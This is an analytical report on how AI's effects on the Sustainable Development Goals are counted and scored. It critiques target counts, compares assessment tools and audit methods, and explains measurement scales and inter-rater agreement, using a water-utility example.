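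These weights affect the result, although nobody chose them for judging AI. Goal 17 has the most targets but little reported effect from AI, with a share of about 15 per cent for benefits in the second count. Without Goal 17, the overall share for benefits would be about 78 per cent instead of 71.

The same problem arises within a single goal. Suppose an AI system helps a water utility file its reports on river quality slightly faster, but also leads the utility to cut off supply to a poor district. The first effect helps one target under Goal 6 and the second hinders another. Each counts as one target, so anyone who subtracts the number hindered from the number helped will conclude that the system has no net effect on Goal 6.

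### Sætra's objections

Sætra calls this approach "more of a counting game" than an analysis of AI's overall impact, because a threat many times greater than a benefit still counts only once. This objection seems decisive against using the totals to show that AI does more good than harm. Better evidence of the same kind would not answer it, because neither count includes the size of an effect.

A count of targets can also include the same effect several times. If AI speeds up innovation and growth, and growth then reduces poverty and hunger, that one effect can add targets under four goals. Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with every target under Goal 1, on poverty. Sætra replies that almost all of this help would come through economic growth, and that recent growth has coincided with rising inequality. On this view, it would be better to credit AI once, under innovation, and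 then examine the effects of that innovation.

This criticism is only partly fair to the study, whose example for target 1.1 is mapping poverty from satellite images. Mapping does not depend on growth, though it does not itself reduce poverty. Double counting can also inflate the harms, since unequal access to AI and its profits is the study's main explanation for harm under several goals, including 1, 4, 8, 9 and 10.

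Much of the evidence comes from closed settings, where researchers control the data and conditions. Sætra doubts that such results will hold in the open systems of ordinary life. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that a significant fraction of the studies used laboratories, limited data sets or prototypes, but still count them. That is reasonable for a survey of AI's possible effects, though not for a claim about its current effects.

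Sætra points out that the same tool can have good and bad uses. One that tracks fish, for example, can serve both conservation and overfishing, which suggests that the count of harms is too low. The evidence rule lowers it further, because a working prototype is evidence of a benefit, while its possible misuse is only a conjecture until someone documents it. In the 2019 draft, Vinuesa and colleagues reported finding that better information about ecosystems may drive overexploitation. In the published article, they call this a conjecture and say that nobody has documented it well enough. The change made the article more careful, but it also shows why harms are harder to count. Still, the possibility of misuse does not show how often it happens, and adding a harm for every benefit would make the count useless.

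One could object that some of the harms in the article have little to do with AI. The article mentions Bitcoin's electricity use and a forecast of electricity use for all information and communications technology. Neither would count under Sætra's rule that AI must be a main factor.

Sætra prefers theoretical analysis, but it leads to very different answers from the target count. Vinuesa and colleagues found that AI could help with every target for water and energy, while Sætra puts both goals among those on which AI has little or no direct effect. Other researchers can check the 2020 study target by target because Vinuesa and colleagues published their reasons and references. One scholar's judgement about the whole economic system would be harder to check.

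### Why published benefits outnumber published harms

Vinuesa and colleagues warn that the gap between the 134 targets AI may help and the 59 it may hinder could be misleading. They expect self-interest to bias AI researchers and companies towards publishing positive results. Harms may also take longer to appear, and few established methods exist for studying them. Their example is target 14.5, on protecting coastal and marine areas. Algorithms can choose the mathematically best set of areas to protect, but nobody had studied how such choices affect fairness in the long run.

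Because one study is enough to count a target, the count is very sensitive to this bias. Suppose that AI's benefits and harms are equally common, and that any one paper has a 10 per cent chance of documenting a link to a given target. If researchers write 15 papers on benefits and four on harms, the chance of at least one link is 79 per cent for benefits (1 − 0.9¹⁵) and 34 per cent for harms (1 − 0.9⁴). The inputs are invented, but the resulting percentages are close to the study's. Publishing habits could therefore produce a gap as large as the one the study found, although this example does not prove that they did.

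The evidence is also geographically biased. The study found only a handful of examples from countries without strong AI research. Much of the work on farming, for instance, was done in wealthy countries, so evidence that AI could help with a target under Goal 2 may come from places where few people go hungry.

### Counting by indicator

*Assessing whether artificial intelligence is an enabler or an inhibitor of sustainability* (Gupta, Langhans and colleagues, 2021) summarises a panel discussion, with an emphasis on transport, and does not include a new count. Six of its eight authors had also worked on the 2020 study. One of its four themes was measuring the relevance of AI and digital technology to the indicators, which are more precise than targets. The panel agreed that people should stop developing AI separately in each sector and look at its effects across society, the economy and the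 environment.

The Bonn Alliance for Sustainability Research describes a more practical attempt, the Digitainable project. Its team looked at World Bank and UN data for an indicator, collected uses of technology that might affect it, and set out the steps by which each use could do so. This is a stricter test than finding one paper, because the team has to explain how the technology would change the statistic. The team called its results "not exhaustive yet". *The Digitalization Sustainability Matrix* (Gupta, Motlagh and Rhyner, 2020) describes a tool that the project used in workshops on Goals 4 and 13. The tool also covers blockchain, virtual reality and 3D printing, so its results are not about AI alone.

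Indicators can also miss effects that a target would include. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Contributions to Sustainable Cities (SDG11)* (2022) matched AI projects to the targets and indicators of Goal 11 and found that some projects fitted a target but none of its indicators. This happened with projects that saved energy in cities, because the relevant indicators are under Goal 7. One project fitted a target whose two indicators compare land use with population growth and count cities where civil society takes part in planning, and neither would have reflected the project's value. Counting indicators would be more exact than counting targets but would leave out some real contributions.

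### How far the 2020 evidence has aged

The 2020 study's definition of AI included chatbots, but its evidence predates the wide use of generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. Its examples include word embeddings, an older technique for representing words as numbers, and software that classifies satellite images. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a survey of AI agents for social good, criticises earlier mappings for not separating systems that predict, systems that generate content and agents that act. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a recount of all 169 targets that covers generative AI.

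Other reviews cover parts of the question. *A systematic review of current AI techniques* (Greif, Röckel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 191 articles, with a focus on environmental studies, and called for more frequent reviews because the field changes quickly. In the *SDG Digital Acceleration Agenda* (2023), ITU and UNDP, the UN's telecommunications and development agencies, state that digital technology can help with at least 70 per cent of the targets. That figure covers only benefits. AI is one kind of digital technology, so under the same rules the share for all digital technology must be at least the 79 per cent found for AI. The agencies' figure is compatible with this only because it is a minimum.

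*Artificial Intelligence use cases adopted by people and their impact*, a review of 342 uses, gives a much less hopeful picture. It sorted the uses by the goals they directly affect: 44.4 per cent concerned Goal 9, on industry and innovation, and 27.2 per cent Goal 3, on health. None directly affected Goals 1, 5, 6, 7 or 15, although the 2020 study had found that AI could help with every target under Goals 1, 6 and 7. The results differ partly because the review leaves out indirect effects and prototypes. But the lack of uses for Goal 1 is consistent with the finding by Gohr and colleagues that no empirical study had applied AI to poverty. The review also had no information on the impact of 221 of the uses.

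The evidence on environmental harm has probably changed most. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* cites recent findings that AI may widen carbon inequality, because it needs a lot of energy and countries differ in their capacity to use it. It also cites studies finding that AI is more likely to benefit sustainability once a country has enough renewable energy, skilled people and capable institutions. A single worldwide entry for "could help" leaves out these conditions. *Between Promises and Hidden Complexities* adds that matching AI to the goals can hide rebound effects, in which a more efficient service becomes cheaper and people use more of it.

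Repeating the 2020 count with newer papers would not solve these problems. Under the one-study rule, a new paper can add a link, but a contrary finding cannot remove one. As researchers publish more, both totals will tend to rise towards 169, making the count less useful for telling targets apart. A language model could search for links much faster than ten academics, but that might only make the totals rise faster. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), researchers had a model list the ways in which uses of AI on phones and wearable devices promote the goals. When two of the researchers checked the list, their agreement with the model was only 61 per cent.

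### What the count is still good for

The 2020 study is still useful as a checklist. Its supplement gives the reasoning and references for each target, which can speed up a first look at all 17 goals. The entries on harm are especially helpful to project teams that have so far considered only benefits. Entries with weak evidence also show researchers where better studies are most needed.

The totals support the narrower claim that by 2020 published sources had linked AI to possible benefits and possible harms under every goal. This is enough to rebut the claim that AI concerns only industry, or that its effects are all good, but it gives regulators little guidance. In *Regulating artificial-intelligence applications to achieve the sustainable development goals*, Goh and Vinuesa (2021) argue that rules should address concrete applications instead of AI in general.

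An assessor of the water utility's forecasting system could start with the entries for Goal 6. The study links AI to possible benefits for all eight of the goal's targets and, judging by the published percentages, to possible harms for five. The assessor would then have to find out which of these effects occur in this city, how large they are and whom they affect. This would require a scale that records size as well as direction.

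## Scoring the effects of one deployment

Assessments of single projects often leave out the size of an effect, as counts of targets do. *Assessing the Sustainable Development Goals in Environmental Assessment* (Ravn Boess and Kørnøv, 2023) collects examples of how people score projects, plans and countries against the goals. It found that environmental assessors mostly mark an effect as positive, negative or neutral.

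The Gothenburg tool, the Digitainability Assessment Framework and the Danish guideline by Laurent and colleagues each add something to those three marks:

| Scheme | What receives a score | Possible scores | Is size part of the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg tool | Each of the 17 goals, once | Direct or indirect positive; none; direct or indirect negative; more knowledge needed | No |
| Digitainability framework | Each indicator, once | Synergy, ambivalent, trade-off, uncertain, bi-directional | No |
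| Danish guideline | Each effect on each goal | From +++ to −−− | Yes, combined with likelihood |

### The Gothenburg tool

*SDG Impact Assessment Tool* (Eriksson, Ahlbäck and colleagues, 2020) explains how to use a free online tool developed in Gothenburg, Sweden. A group of people, ideally with varied expertise, first describes the project's place, period and scale and, preferably, what would happen without the project. The group then sorts the goals by relevance, which only sets the order of work. For each goal it chooses one of the six answers and writes down its reasons. The result is a chart with a coloured square for every goal.

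The tool separates direct from indirect effects much as Sætra does. If a village digs a well and installs a pump, the direct benefit is to Goal 6, because more people have clean water. The indirect benefit is to Goal 3, because clean water carries fewer infections. "Direct" and "indirect" describe how an effect comes about, not how large it is, and the villagers may well care most about the illness the well prevents.

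Users can give only one answer per goal, which is a problem when a project both helps and harms the same goal. Under Goal 6, the water utility's forecasting project saves 80 million litres a year but leaves 100 more poor households with restricted supply. Eriksson and colleagues tell users to score the effect that matters more and describe the other in the text box. Scoring the benefit may be reasonable, but anyone who looks only at the chart will then see no harm to Goal 6. An assessor can avoid this by completing the tool twice, once for benefits and once for harms.

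The web page for the Gothenburg Centre for Sustainable Development's *SDG Impact Assessment Tool* describes its assessments as inherently subjective and preliminary. It says that results from different assessments are not directly comparable and should not be used as a label or a sales argument. In *Online Tool Shows Impact on the SDGs*, an article from the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, Ahlbäck suggests a more limited kind of comparison. If several municipalities use the tool in the same way, he says, they will find it easier to agree on the challenges they share. They can do this by comparing their written reasons, without ranking their charts.

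### The Digitainability framework

Gupta and Rhyner (2022), in *Mindful Application of Digitalization for Sustainable Development*, work at the level of indicators. Their framework came out of the Digitainable project in Bonn, and its name joins "digitalisation" to "sustainability". The assessor describes the technology, who runs it, whom it serves and which indicators it is meant to improve. The assessor then goes through the whole indicator list, picks out those that the technology could logically affect, and gives each one an impact type:

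| Type | Meaning | Example from Gupta and Rhyner |
|---|---|---|
| Synergy | The technology helps the indicator | Wider mobile coverage leads more people to use the internet |
| Trade-off | The technology helps one indicator but hinders this one | Digital health services increase the demand for energy |
| Ambivalent | The technology both helps and hinders the indicator | AI consumes a lot of energy but can also help to save it |
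| Uncertain | An effect seems likely but the evidence is missing, or people disagree about it | Blockchain, a technology for shared digital records, may affect energy demand and access to finance |
| Bi-directional | The technology affects the indicator and also depends on it | Smart grids and access to electricity |

("Synergy" and "trade-off" normally describe links between two goals. Here they describe what a technology does to an indicator.)

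Assessors also give each entry one of three levels of evidence. Level 1 is an opinion, level 2 is a judgement with reasons, and level 3 is support from published research or practitioner knowledge. Gupta and Rhyner encourage assessors to reach level 3 but accept the lower levels as a start. The framework's best feature is that it records evidence separately from impact type, so a reader can see at once when a claimed benefit is only an opinion. But level 3 is broad enough that a single laboratory test and a ten-year field trial could both reach it.

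The five types do not form a scale. "Bi-directional" does not indicate whether an effect is good or bad, and an effect could easily be both bi-directional and uncertain. An assessor who wants to count the indicators a system harms would have to reread each bi-directional entry.

### Satellite images for disaster planning

Gupta and Rhyner tried the framework on three technologies, including machine learning that analyses satellite images to help authorities plan for disasters. The machine learning is meant to reduce the number of people killed or otherwise affected by disasters, an indicator under both Goal 1 and Goal 13. They report 25 indicators with possible synergies and seven with trade-offs.

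Their summary table is much shorter. It lists 13 synergies and four trade-offs, along with six uncertain and two bi-directional effects. The text and tables also disagree in the other two tests:

| Test | Synergies in the text | Synergies in the table | Trade-offs in the text | Trade-offs in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sites for air-quality sensors in Münster, Germany | 14 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
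| Blockchain for healthcare | 16 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Machine learning on satellite images | 25 | 13 | 7 | 4 |

Some of the gap may come from shortening, since Gupta and Rhyner put the full results in separate spreadsheets. But shortening cannot explain the gap in the sensor test, where the table has more entries than the text. Repeated indicators also cause confusion. Two of the four trade-offs in the satellite table are statistics on the use of materials that the UN lists under both Goal 8 and Goal 12, so the four entries have six indicator numbers. In the sensor test, these same two statistics are trade-offs under Goal 8 and "uncertain" under Goal 12, although only the indicator numbers differ.

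The ratio of synergies to trade-offs in the satellite test is therefore 3.6 to 1 using the totals in the text, 3.3 to 1 using the table, and 2.2 to 1 if every indicator number counts. The software is the same in each case, so the totals depend on how the entries are counted. The discrepancy does not show that any particular entry is wrong. Readers can check the entries only if the assessor publishes the full list, rather than just "25 against 7".

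The individual entries are more informative than the totals. All four trade-offs concern resources: energy use and carbon dioxide emissions, each relative to economic output, and two measures of material use. Gupta and Rhyner attribute these trade-offs to the energy and equipment needed to train and run the model. They do not give amounts, so a small model on one computer would receive the same four entries as a model that occupied a data centre.

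Several of the synergies are weaker than they look, including those with the indicators for the share of land covered by forest, the share of city dwellers in slums, and the share of rural people who live near an all-season road. A model can map forests, slums and roads from satellite images, but it changes these figures only if somebody uses the map to protect a forest, improve housing or build a road. Assessors should therefore separate effects on an indicator from help in measuring it. The summary table cites a publication for only four of the 13 synergies.

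It is also hard to distinguish "trade-off" from "ambivalent". *Operationalizing Digitainability* (Gupta, Campos Zeballos and colleagues, 2023) describes a spring school where one group of experts applied the framework to AI for managing land. The group classed the effects on energy use and emissions, both relative to economic output, as ambivalent because AI might save energy elsewhere. In the satellite test, the same two indicators are trade-offs. For discrimination, the group also saw both possible benefits and harms, but chose "trade-off" because it judged the harms to be greater. The choice between the two types thus depended on a judgement about the relative size of the benefits and harms, which the framework has no place to record.

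### The Danish guideline

Laurent and colleagues do ask about size. The assessor lists the changes that a project would bring about, links each one to the goals it affects, and then makes three judgements about every link. Direction is positive or negative. Likelihood is likely (above 67 per cent), possible (33 to 67 per cent) or unlikely (below 33 per cent). Magnitude is large (50 to 100 per cent), moderate (20 to 50), small (5 to 20) or negligible (below 5). The percentages for magnitude compare the effect with the most that anyone could achieve on the target. A table then converts likelihood and magnitude into a score:

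| Magnitude | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | +++ or −−− | ++ or −− | + or − |
| Moderate | ++ or −− | + or − | 0 |
| Small | + or − | 0 | 0 |
| Negligible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Laurent and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect effects only to help assessors think of effects they might otherwise miss. The distinction does not affect the score.

One worked example is an algorithm that cancels the noise of building sites in Copenhagen by playing sound through loudspeakers. The effects scored are the changes the algorithm causes, such as more metal mined, more loudspeakers made, more electricity used and less noise for the neighbours, rather than the algorithm itself. Less noise helps Goals 3 (health) and 11 (cities). But the loudspeakers may run on diesel generators, and the fuel harms several goals, including Goal 3. Because each effect has its own score, a reader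 can see both the benefit and the harm to health, whereas an assessor using the Gothenburg tool would have to choose one.

The conversion table can also give a larger expected harm a milder score than a smaller one, because one step down in likelihood changes the score as much as one step down in magnitude, whatever the actual percentages are. Suppose one harm has a magnitude of 45 per cent and a likelihood of 30 per cent. It is moderate and unlikely, so it scores 0. Another harm has a magnitude of 6 per cent and a likelihood of 70 per cent. It is small and likely, so it scores −. Yet multiplying magnitude by likelihood gives an expected harm of 13.5 per cent for the first and 4.2 per cent for the second.

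A single minus can also stand for a near-certain nuisance or for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening. Most people would handle these differently, for example by compensating neighbours for the nuisance and redesigning the system to prevent the disaster. Laurent and colleagues let assessors enter percentages instead of words. Assessors with good grounds for their percentages should publish them beside the signs.

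There is also no rule for adding up the signs. In another worked example, a better battery speeds up the move to electric cars in Denmark. Laurent and colleagues write up the results in a long and a short version to illustrate two ways of reporting. In the long version, they write that, based on the scores, the project's overall contribution may be neither positive nor negative. In the short version, they describe the net effect as positive for the social, economic and environmental sides of sustainability. They add in both that the overall verdict depends on how much each goal matters, but a reader's impression of the battery would still depend on which version they read.

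### Kinds of scale and their arithmetic

Whether an assessor may add, average or only count scores depends on what the scores mean. There are four common kinds of scale:

| Kind of scale | Example | What makes sense | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal: categories without an order | The five Digitainability types | Counting the entries in each category | Ranking, adding or averaging |
| Ordinal: an order, but unknown distances | The Danish scores from −−− to +++ | Ranking; finding the middle score | Adding or averaging |
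| Interval: equal steps, arbitrary zero | The temperature of a river in degrees Celsius | Differences and averages | Ratios: 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 |
| Ratio: equal steps and a true zero | Litres, households, tonnes | Sums, averages and ratios in one unit | Adding litres to tonnes |

People often turn words or signs into numbers and then treat the numbers as quantities. Suppose an assessor using the Gothenburg tool records one direct benefit and two indirect harms for a system. If a direct effect counts 2 and an indirect effect counts 1, the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the system looks neutral. If a direct effect counts 3, the total is +1, and the system looks beneficial. If it counts 1.5, the total is −0.5, and the system looks harmful. All three sets of numbers rank direct effects above indirect ones, and the tool gives no basis for choosing among them, so the verdict depends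 entirely on which numbers the assessor picks.

The Gothenburg answers rank benefits above no effect and no effect above harms. The order within the benefits and within the harms is unreliable, because a direct effect isn't necessarily more important than an indirect one.

Ordinal scores can still support firm conclusions. If one version of a system scores at least as well as another on every effect, and better on at least one, it ranks higher whatever numbers the assessor gives to the steps, as long as the numbers keep the steps in order. If each version is better on some effects, the ranking may depend on the numbers. An assessor can test this by trying several sets of numbers that keep the same order. If the ranking changes, the assessor cannot tell from the scores alone which version is better.

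The position of zero matters too. Ravn Boess and Kørnøv reproduce a chart by COWI, a consultancy, that compares designs for a stormwater tunnel in Copenhagen on eight goals. A score of 3 stands for the level of impact without the project, lower scores for a smaller impact and higher scores for a greater one. The chart works well for comparing designs goal by goal. But adding up the scores would give a design that changed nothing a total of 24. Leaving out two goals would reduce that total to 18, as if a quarter of the impact had gone. Subtracting 3 from every score first would solve this, though it would not make the steps between scores equal.

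The same caution applies to the five-step ratings in Züger and colleagues' audits and to the −3 to +3 scale that researchers use for links between goals. On either scale, equal steps between numbers may stand for unequal differences in effect.

### What to record for each effect

An assessor loses less information by recording the parts of a judgement separately. At a minimum these are direction, size, likelihood, reversibility and the number of people affected. Suppose the water utility's restrictions cut off the affected households for three hours a day in dry months. The record might begin like this:

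| Effect | Direction | Size | People affected | Likelihood | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less water lost (Goal 6) | Benefit | 80 million litres a year | All customers | Already measured | Yes, if the project ends |
| Supply restricted (Goals 6 and 10) | Harm | Three hours a day in dry months | 100 households | Already happening | Yes, within a day |
| Emissions from electricity (Goal 13) | Harm | 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year | Everyone, very slightly | Near certain | Not for centuries |
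| Illness from lack of water (Goal 3) | Not known | Not known | Up to 100 households | Not known | Not known |
| Land cleared (Goal 15) | None | 0 hectares | None | Checked: no building work | Does not apply |

The size of the effect on each person and the number of people affected need separate columns because the same total can describe different situations. If 100 households lose water for three hours a day, the daily total is 300 household-hours, the same as if 15 households lose it for 20 hours a day. The 100 households can fill buckets in advance, while the 15 can hardly live at home. In the Danish guideline, magnitude covers both the share of the population affected and how long the effect lasts, so the score may not show this difference.

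Reversibility affects what a utility can safely try. A utility can test a new restriction rule for a month if ending the rule restores the supply. It should be much more careful about pumping extra groundwater, because some aquifers compact when they are drained and never again hold as much water. The three schemes have no separate entry for reversibility. An assessor could mention it in the written reasons, but would have to think of it unprompted.

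Likelihood also differs from strength of evidence. An engineer may have excellent evidence that a pump has a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, but only a hunch that customers will probably complain. One of the rating scales in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a prototype for outside checks on AI, mixes several questions. At one level, there is "some reason to think" that the benefits outweigh the harms, and the team has no plan for reducing the harms. At the next, the evidence is strong but there is still no plan. A team could move up a level by commissioning another study, without changing anything for the people its system affects.

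It is better to assess a harm separately from the plans to reduce it. Ravn Boess and Kørnøv describe an exercise that did this for a new metro line in Copenhagen. It linked the line's predicted effects to the SDG targets, rated them as positive, negative or neutral, and indicated how the planned countermeasures would change each rating. Readers can therefore see how much of a good result depends on measures that the builder has not yet carried out.

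The record also needs a date. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of openly shared AI, notes that the effects of AI can spread over time, so a single, generic disclosure can easily miss them. The utility might retrain its model or extend the restrictions to another district, either of which would make last year's figures obsolete.

### "No effect" and "not known"

The table above lists land cleared as "none" because somebody checked and found none, but illness as "not known" because nobody has asked the households. If both were scored 0, readers could not tell which effect had been checked.

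Eriksson and colleagues distinguish "no impact" from an unknown impact and treat a gap in knowledge as a finding. Their "no impact" answer still covers both goals unrelated to the project and goals on which its effect is negligible. Gupta and Rhyner also have a separate category for unknowns, "uncertain", but it includes both missing evidence and disagreement. The group that studied AI for land management chose "uncertain" for most of the targets under Goal 10, on inequality, because it found little empirical evidence. An empty cell in Gupta and Rhyner's framework is harder to interpret, since the assessor may have judged the indicator irrelevant or overlooked it.

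Laurent and colleagues treat unknowns much less carefully. They tell assessors to class an effect as unlikely if they cannot determine its likelihood. A moderate or small effect of unknown likelihood therefore scores 0, the same as a negligible one. To make their charts easier to read, they also leave out effects that score 0, which removes about half of the effects in the battery example. The accompanying spreadsheet still gives the reasons, but someone who sees only the chart cannot tell whether a missing effect is negligible, unlikely or unexamined.

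Scoring unknown effects as 0 also rewards ignorance. If the water utility never visits the restricted households, its score for Goal 3 is 0. If it visits them and finds that children have fallen ill, its score becomes negative. The utility gets a worse score for checking, even if the same number of children are ill in both cases.

Treating unknown effects as "no effect" can greatly change a summary. Suppose an assessor finds that a system helps five goals, harms two and has unknown effects on the other ten. The assessor would then report that the system harms two goals, when the true number could be anywhere from two to twelve. The assessor should report that range instead of two.

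Counting every unknown as a harm would be no better, because almost any new system would then fail. Eriksson and colleagues also warn against "paralysis from analysis", in which demands for scientific evidence prevent any assessment. The assessor can instead ask whether an unknown could change the decision. If the utility would keep the system even under the worst plausible answer, the assessor can record the gap and move on. Otherwise, somebody has to find out, and the right step depends on why the answer is missing. If nobody has looked, a few visits may be enough, but if good studies disagree, the assessor may need to run a trial or wait. For the utility, an interviewer could probably visit all 100 households within a few weeks.

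## Who scores, on what evidence, and how far scorers agree

An interviewer who has just visited the restricted households will probably score the water utility's system differently from the engineer who built it. They have seen different evidence, and the engineer has more to lose from a bad score.

### Four kinds of scorer

| Scorer | Knows most about | May overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own team | How the system works, what it costs and what its logs record | Harms that would embarrass the team; people who are not customers |
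| Outside experts | Published research and similar projects elsewhere | Local facts; effects outside their own field |
| Auditors | What documents and staff reveal under questioning | Anything the owner withholds; faults that could cost them future access or fees |
| People affected | What the system changes in their daily lives | Distant effects, such as emissions; systems they do not know are in use |

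The project's own team often has to supply the facts because nobody else has the data, and one person rarely knows enough to do it alone. Some questions in the Government of the Netherlands' self-assessment questionnaire, *AI Impact assessment 2.0* (2024), need a data scientist and others need a legal expert.

The larger problem is the scorers' motive. AlgorithmWatch's *The EU’s empty promises on sustainable border AI* describes BorderForce, a border surveillance project that counts as environmentally sustainable on the circular grounds that it will "enhance sustainability of border infrastructure and resources".

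Claims by large companies can be weak too. The climate analyst Ketan Joshi collected prominent claims that AI benefits the climate, including some from Microsoft's and Google's sustainability reports, and sorted them by the type of AI and the type of evidence behind them (Beyond Fossil Fuels, 2026). According to Friends of the Earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026), he found no case in which a consumer system such as ChatGPT had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions. Environmental groups commissioned the analysis, so they have a motive as well, but a company could rebut this finding by publishing one good measurement of such a cut.

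AlgorithmWatch's *Using AI responsibly* recommends that teams publish their self-assessments, ideally to everyone. This lets outsiders find the weak answers, though it does not make the team impartial.

Outside experts can tell the utility whether similar forecasts worked in other cities. They know less about this city and tend to notice what their training covers, so a hydrologist will probably think of the aquifer before households' bills. Some of the academics who counted targets in 2020 had to judge goals far from their own fields.

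Experts can use several kinds of evidence. The *eaSi-system*, a framework from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, uses a literature search to find a technology's direct effects and focus groups to explore the links between goals. For effects along the supply chain, it adds figures such as emissions and household survey data. Some of these are proxies, which stand in for figures the assessor cannot get. For instance, if nobody has recorded how much water the restricted households lack, the assessor might use the number of tanker deliveries to their streets.

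The people affected are often the only ones who know how they cope with a system. A household may be storing water in open buckets, for example, which no meter records. But the worst-off may be the hardest to reach, and a tenant who fears eviction may not complain to a stranger. An assessor who talks to ten households can learn what kinds of harm occur, but not how common they are unless the ten are a fair sample.

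It seems best to take each fact from whoever is closest to it and leave the scoring to someone with no stake in the project. For the utility, engineers would supply the figures for litres and electricity use, and households would report their hours without water.

### The Impact-AI method

The Impact-AI method, by Züger and colleagues, is one of the most detailed attempts to score AI projects from outside. It audits systems already in use, in four main steps.

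To prepare, the auditors talk to the project's owners, read public material and ask for unpublished documents, such as funding details, earlier audits and technical documentation. They also interview independent experts in the project's field. They then drop questions that do not fit and add others.

**Interviews.** The 218 questions cover 68 topics, spread over four interviews:

| Interview | Who answers | Example of what the auditors ask |
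|---|---|---|
| Project governance | Organisational lead | Did the team consider ways to get the same result without an algorithm? |
| Project sustainability | Organisational lead | Can people affected by the system submit complaints? |
| System facts | Technical lead | What makes the model perform better or worse? |
| System sustainability | Technical lead | Does the team measure energy use and emissions? |

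The auditors follow an interview guide but can pursue unexpected answers. They record and transcribe every interview. If they also interview users or affected people, they choose them for their relevance to the case, not at random.

**Coding.** The auditors label each relevant passage in the transcripts and documents with the criterion it concerns. They add new labels for matters the criteria do not cover. The labels make it possible to trace a rating back to what somebody said.

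Each of the 32 criteria has a question, and the auditors rate the answer on a five-step scale from green (positive) to red (negative). Ten criteria concern social sustainability, seven concern governance, and three concern the economy. There are four each for transparency and participation, for the model and its data, and for the environment.

The rating step relies heavily on the auditor's judgment. Many of the questions ask whether something is "sufficiently" done or "convincing", and two careful people could answer them differently. Züger and colleagues suggest describing the best and worst case for each criterion, which would help, but they give no figure for how often two auditors choose the same colour.

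Another weakness is that the environmental questions ask only whether the team has sufficiently considered energy, emissions and materials. A team that carefully measured a large carbon footprint could therefore get a better colour than one that never measured a small footprint. The colour is useful feedback for the team, but an assessor scoring Goal 13 still needs to know the size of the footprint in tonnes.

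### Comparing audits of unlike projects

Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they submitted their paper in January 2026. Both audited projects used AI to support democracy, but the auditors had to adapt some questions to each, mainly those on harms, side effects and technical details. They argue that the results are still comparable because most questions and all the criteria stay the same.

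Comparing scores across projects is more convincing for some criteria than for others. A working complaints channel means much the same for a chatbot as for a flood warning system. "Appropriate measures" against harm are harder to compare, because a chatbot might give a wrong answer, while people might drown if a flood warning fails. Two projects with the same colour rating on that criterion could expose people to very different dangers.

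In an interview with Döbereiner, *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger said that both audited projects belonged to established non-governmental organisations. One fights disinformation and the other helps people form political opinions. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), where the team works, now lists three case studies on democracy. According to HIIG's *Impact AI*, the first is of Full Fact AI, software that helps journalists and fact-checkers find claims worth checking but leaves people to decide whether those claims are true. The team's published report on it covers strengths, possible improvements and recommendations. As of early December 2026, this is the only assessment report on HIIG's publication list, so outsiders cannot yet compare the ratings of different projects.

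The method has also changed. HIIG now describes seven steps and 25 criteria, so a rating from an early audit may have no exact match in a later one.

Participation is voluntary. HIIG's *Call for Projects*, from October 2026, invites companies, research institutions and non-governmental organisations to apply, and offers them independent, non-commercial feedback. Owners who expect a bad result can decide not to apply, so the audited projects will probably look better than AI projects in general.

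### How often independent methods pick the same goals

Scorers can disagree about which goals a piece of work concerns before they score it. In *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals*, Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki (2020) tested this on research publications. They used the official targets and indicators to write search terms for six goals, then ran their own search and one by the publisher Elsevier on the same database for the years 2015 to 2018.

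For each of the six goals, fewer than 25 per cent of the publications found by the two searches appeared in both. One reason for the low overlap is that the Bergen search usually required a word for an action, such as "reduce", as well as a topic. Without most of the action words, the overlap for Goal 3 (health) rose to 56 per cent, the highest in the study. Even then, over 900,000 publications on health appeared in only one of the searches.

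The remaining differences came largely from judgements about relevance. Elsevier's search placed a publication under Goal 13 if it contained the phrase "climate change". Armitage and colleagues also required a related idea from the targets, such as adaptation. But where a target mentions only a category, they searched for the names of individual countries and diseases, so their search could find a paper on dengue in Ghana that never used the words "neglected tropical disease".

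These choices changed how countries ranked on their contribution to each goal. For Goal 14, on oceans, nine countries changed position. An organisation that wants to look good could pick whichever method ranks it higher.

Keyword searches are cruder than reading, so people who read the same project description would probably agree more often than these searches did. For each goal, Armitage and two colleagues independently judged the relevance of 30 publications from their own search, then discussed them until they agreed. They found between 80 and 97 per cent relevant, depending on the goal. But the article reports only the verdicts after discussion, so it does not show how often three informed people agree at first.

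There is much less evidence on whether people agree about effects. The 61 per cent agreement in *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* was between two researchers and a language model, so it does not measure how far two people would agree on the direction and size of one system's effects. Assessors who want to know how reliable their scores are will have to measure agreement themselves.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

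Suppose two assessors independently go through the same list of 50 possible effects of the water utility's system, and mark each as "harm" or "no harm":

| | Second assessor: harm | Second assessor: no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: harm | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| First assessor: no harm | 4 | 38 | 42 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 effects, or 84 percent. Most of this agreement comes from the 38 effects that neither thought harmful; both marked the other 4 as harms. If each had picked eight harms at random, the chance that both marked a given effect as a harm would be 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.026, and the chance that neither did would be 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.706. They would therefore be expected to agree on about 73 percent of the effects by chance.

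Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.73) ÷ (1 − 0.73), or about 0.4. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. These assessors are well short of reliable, particularly on harms. They agreed on only four of the 12 effects that at least one of them marked as a harm.

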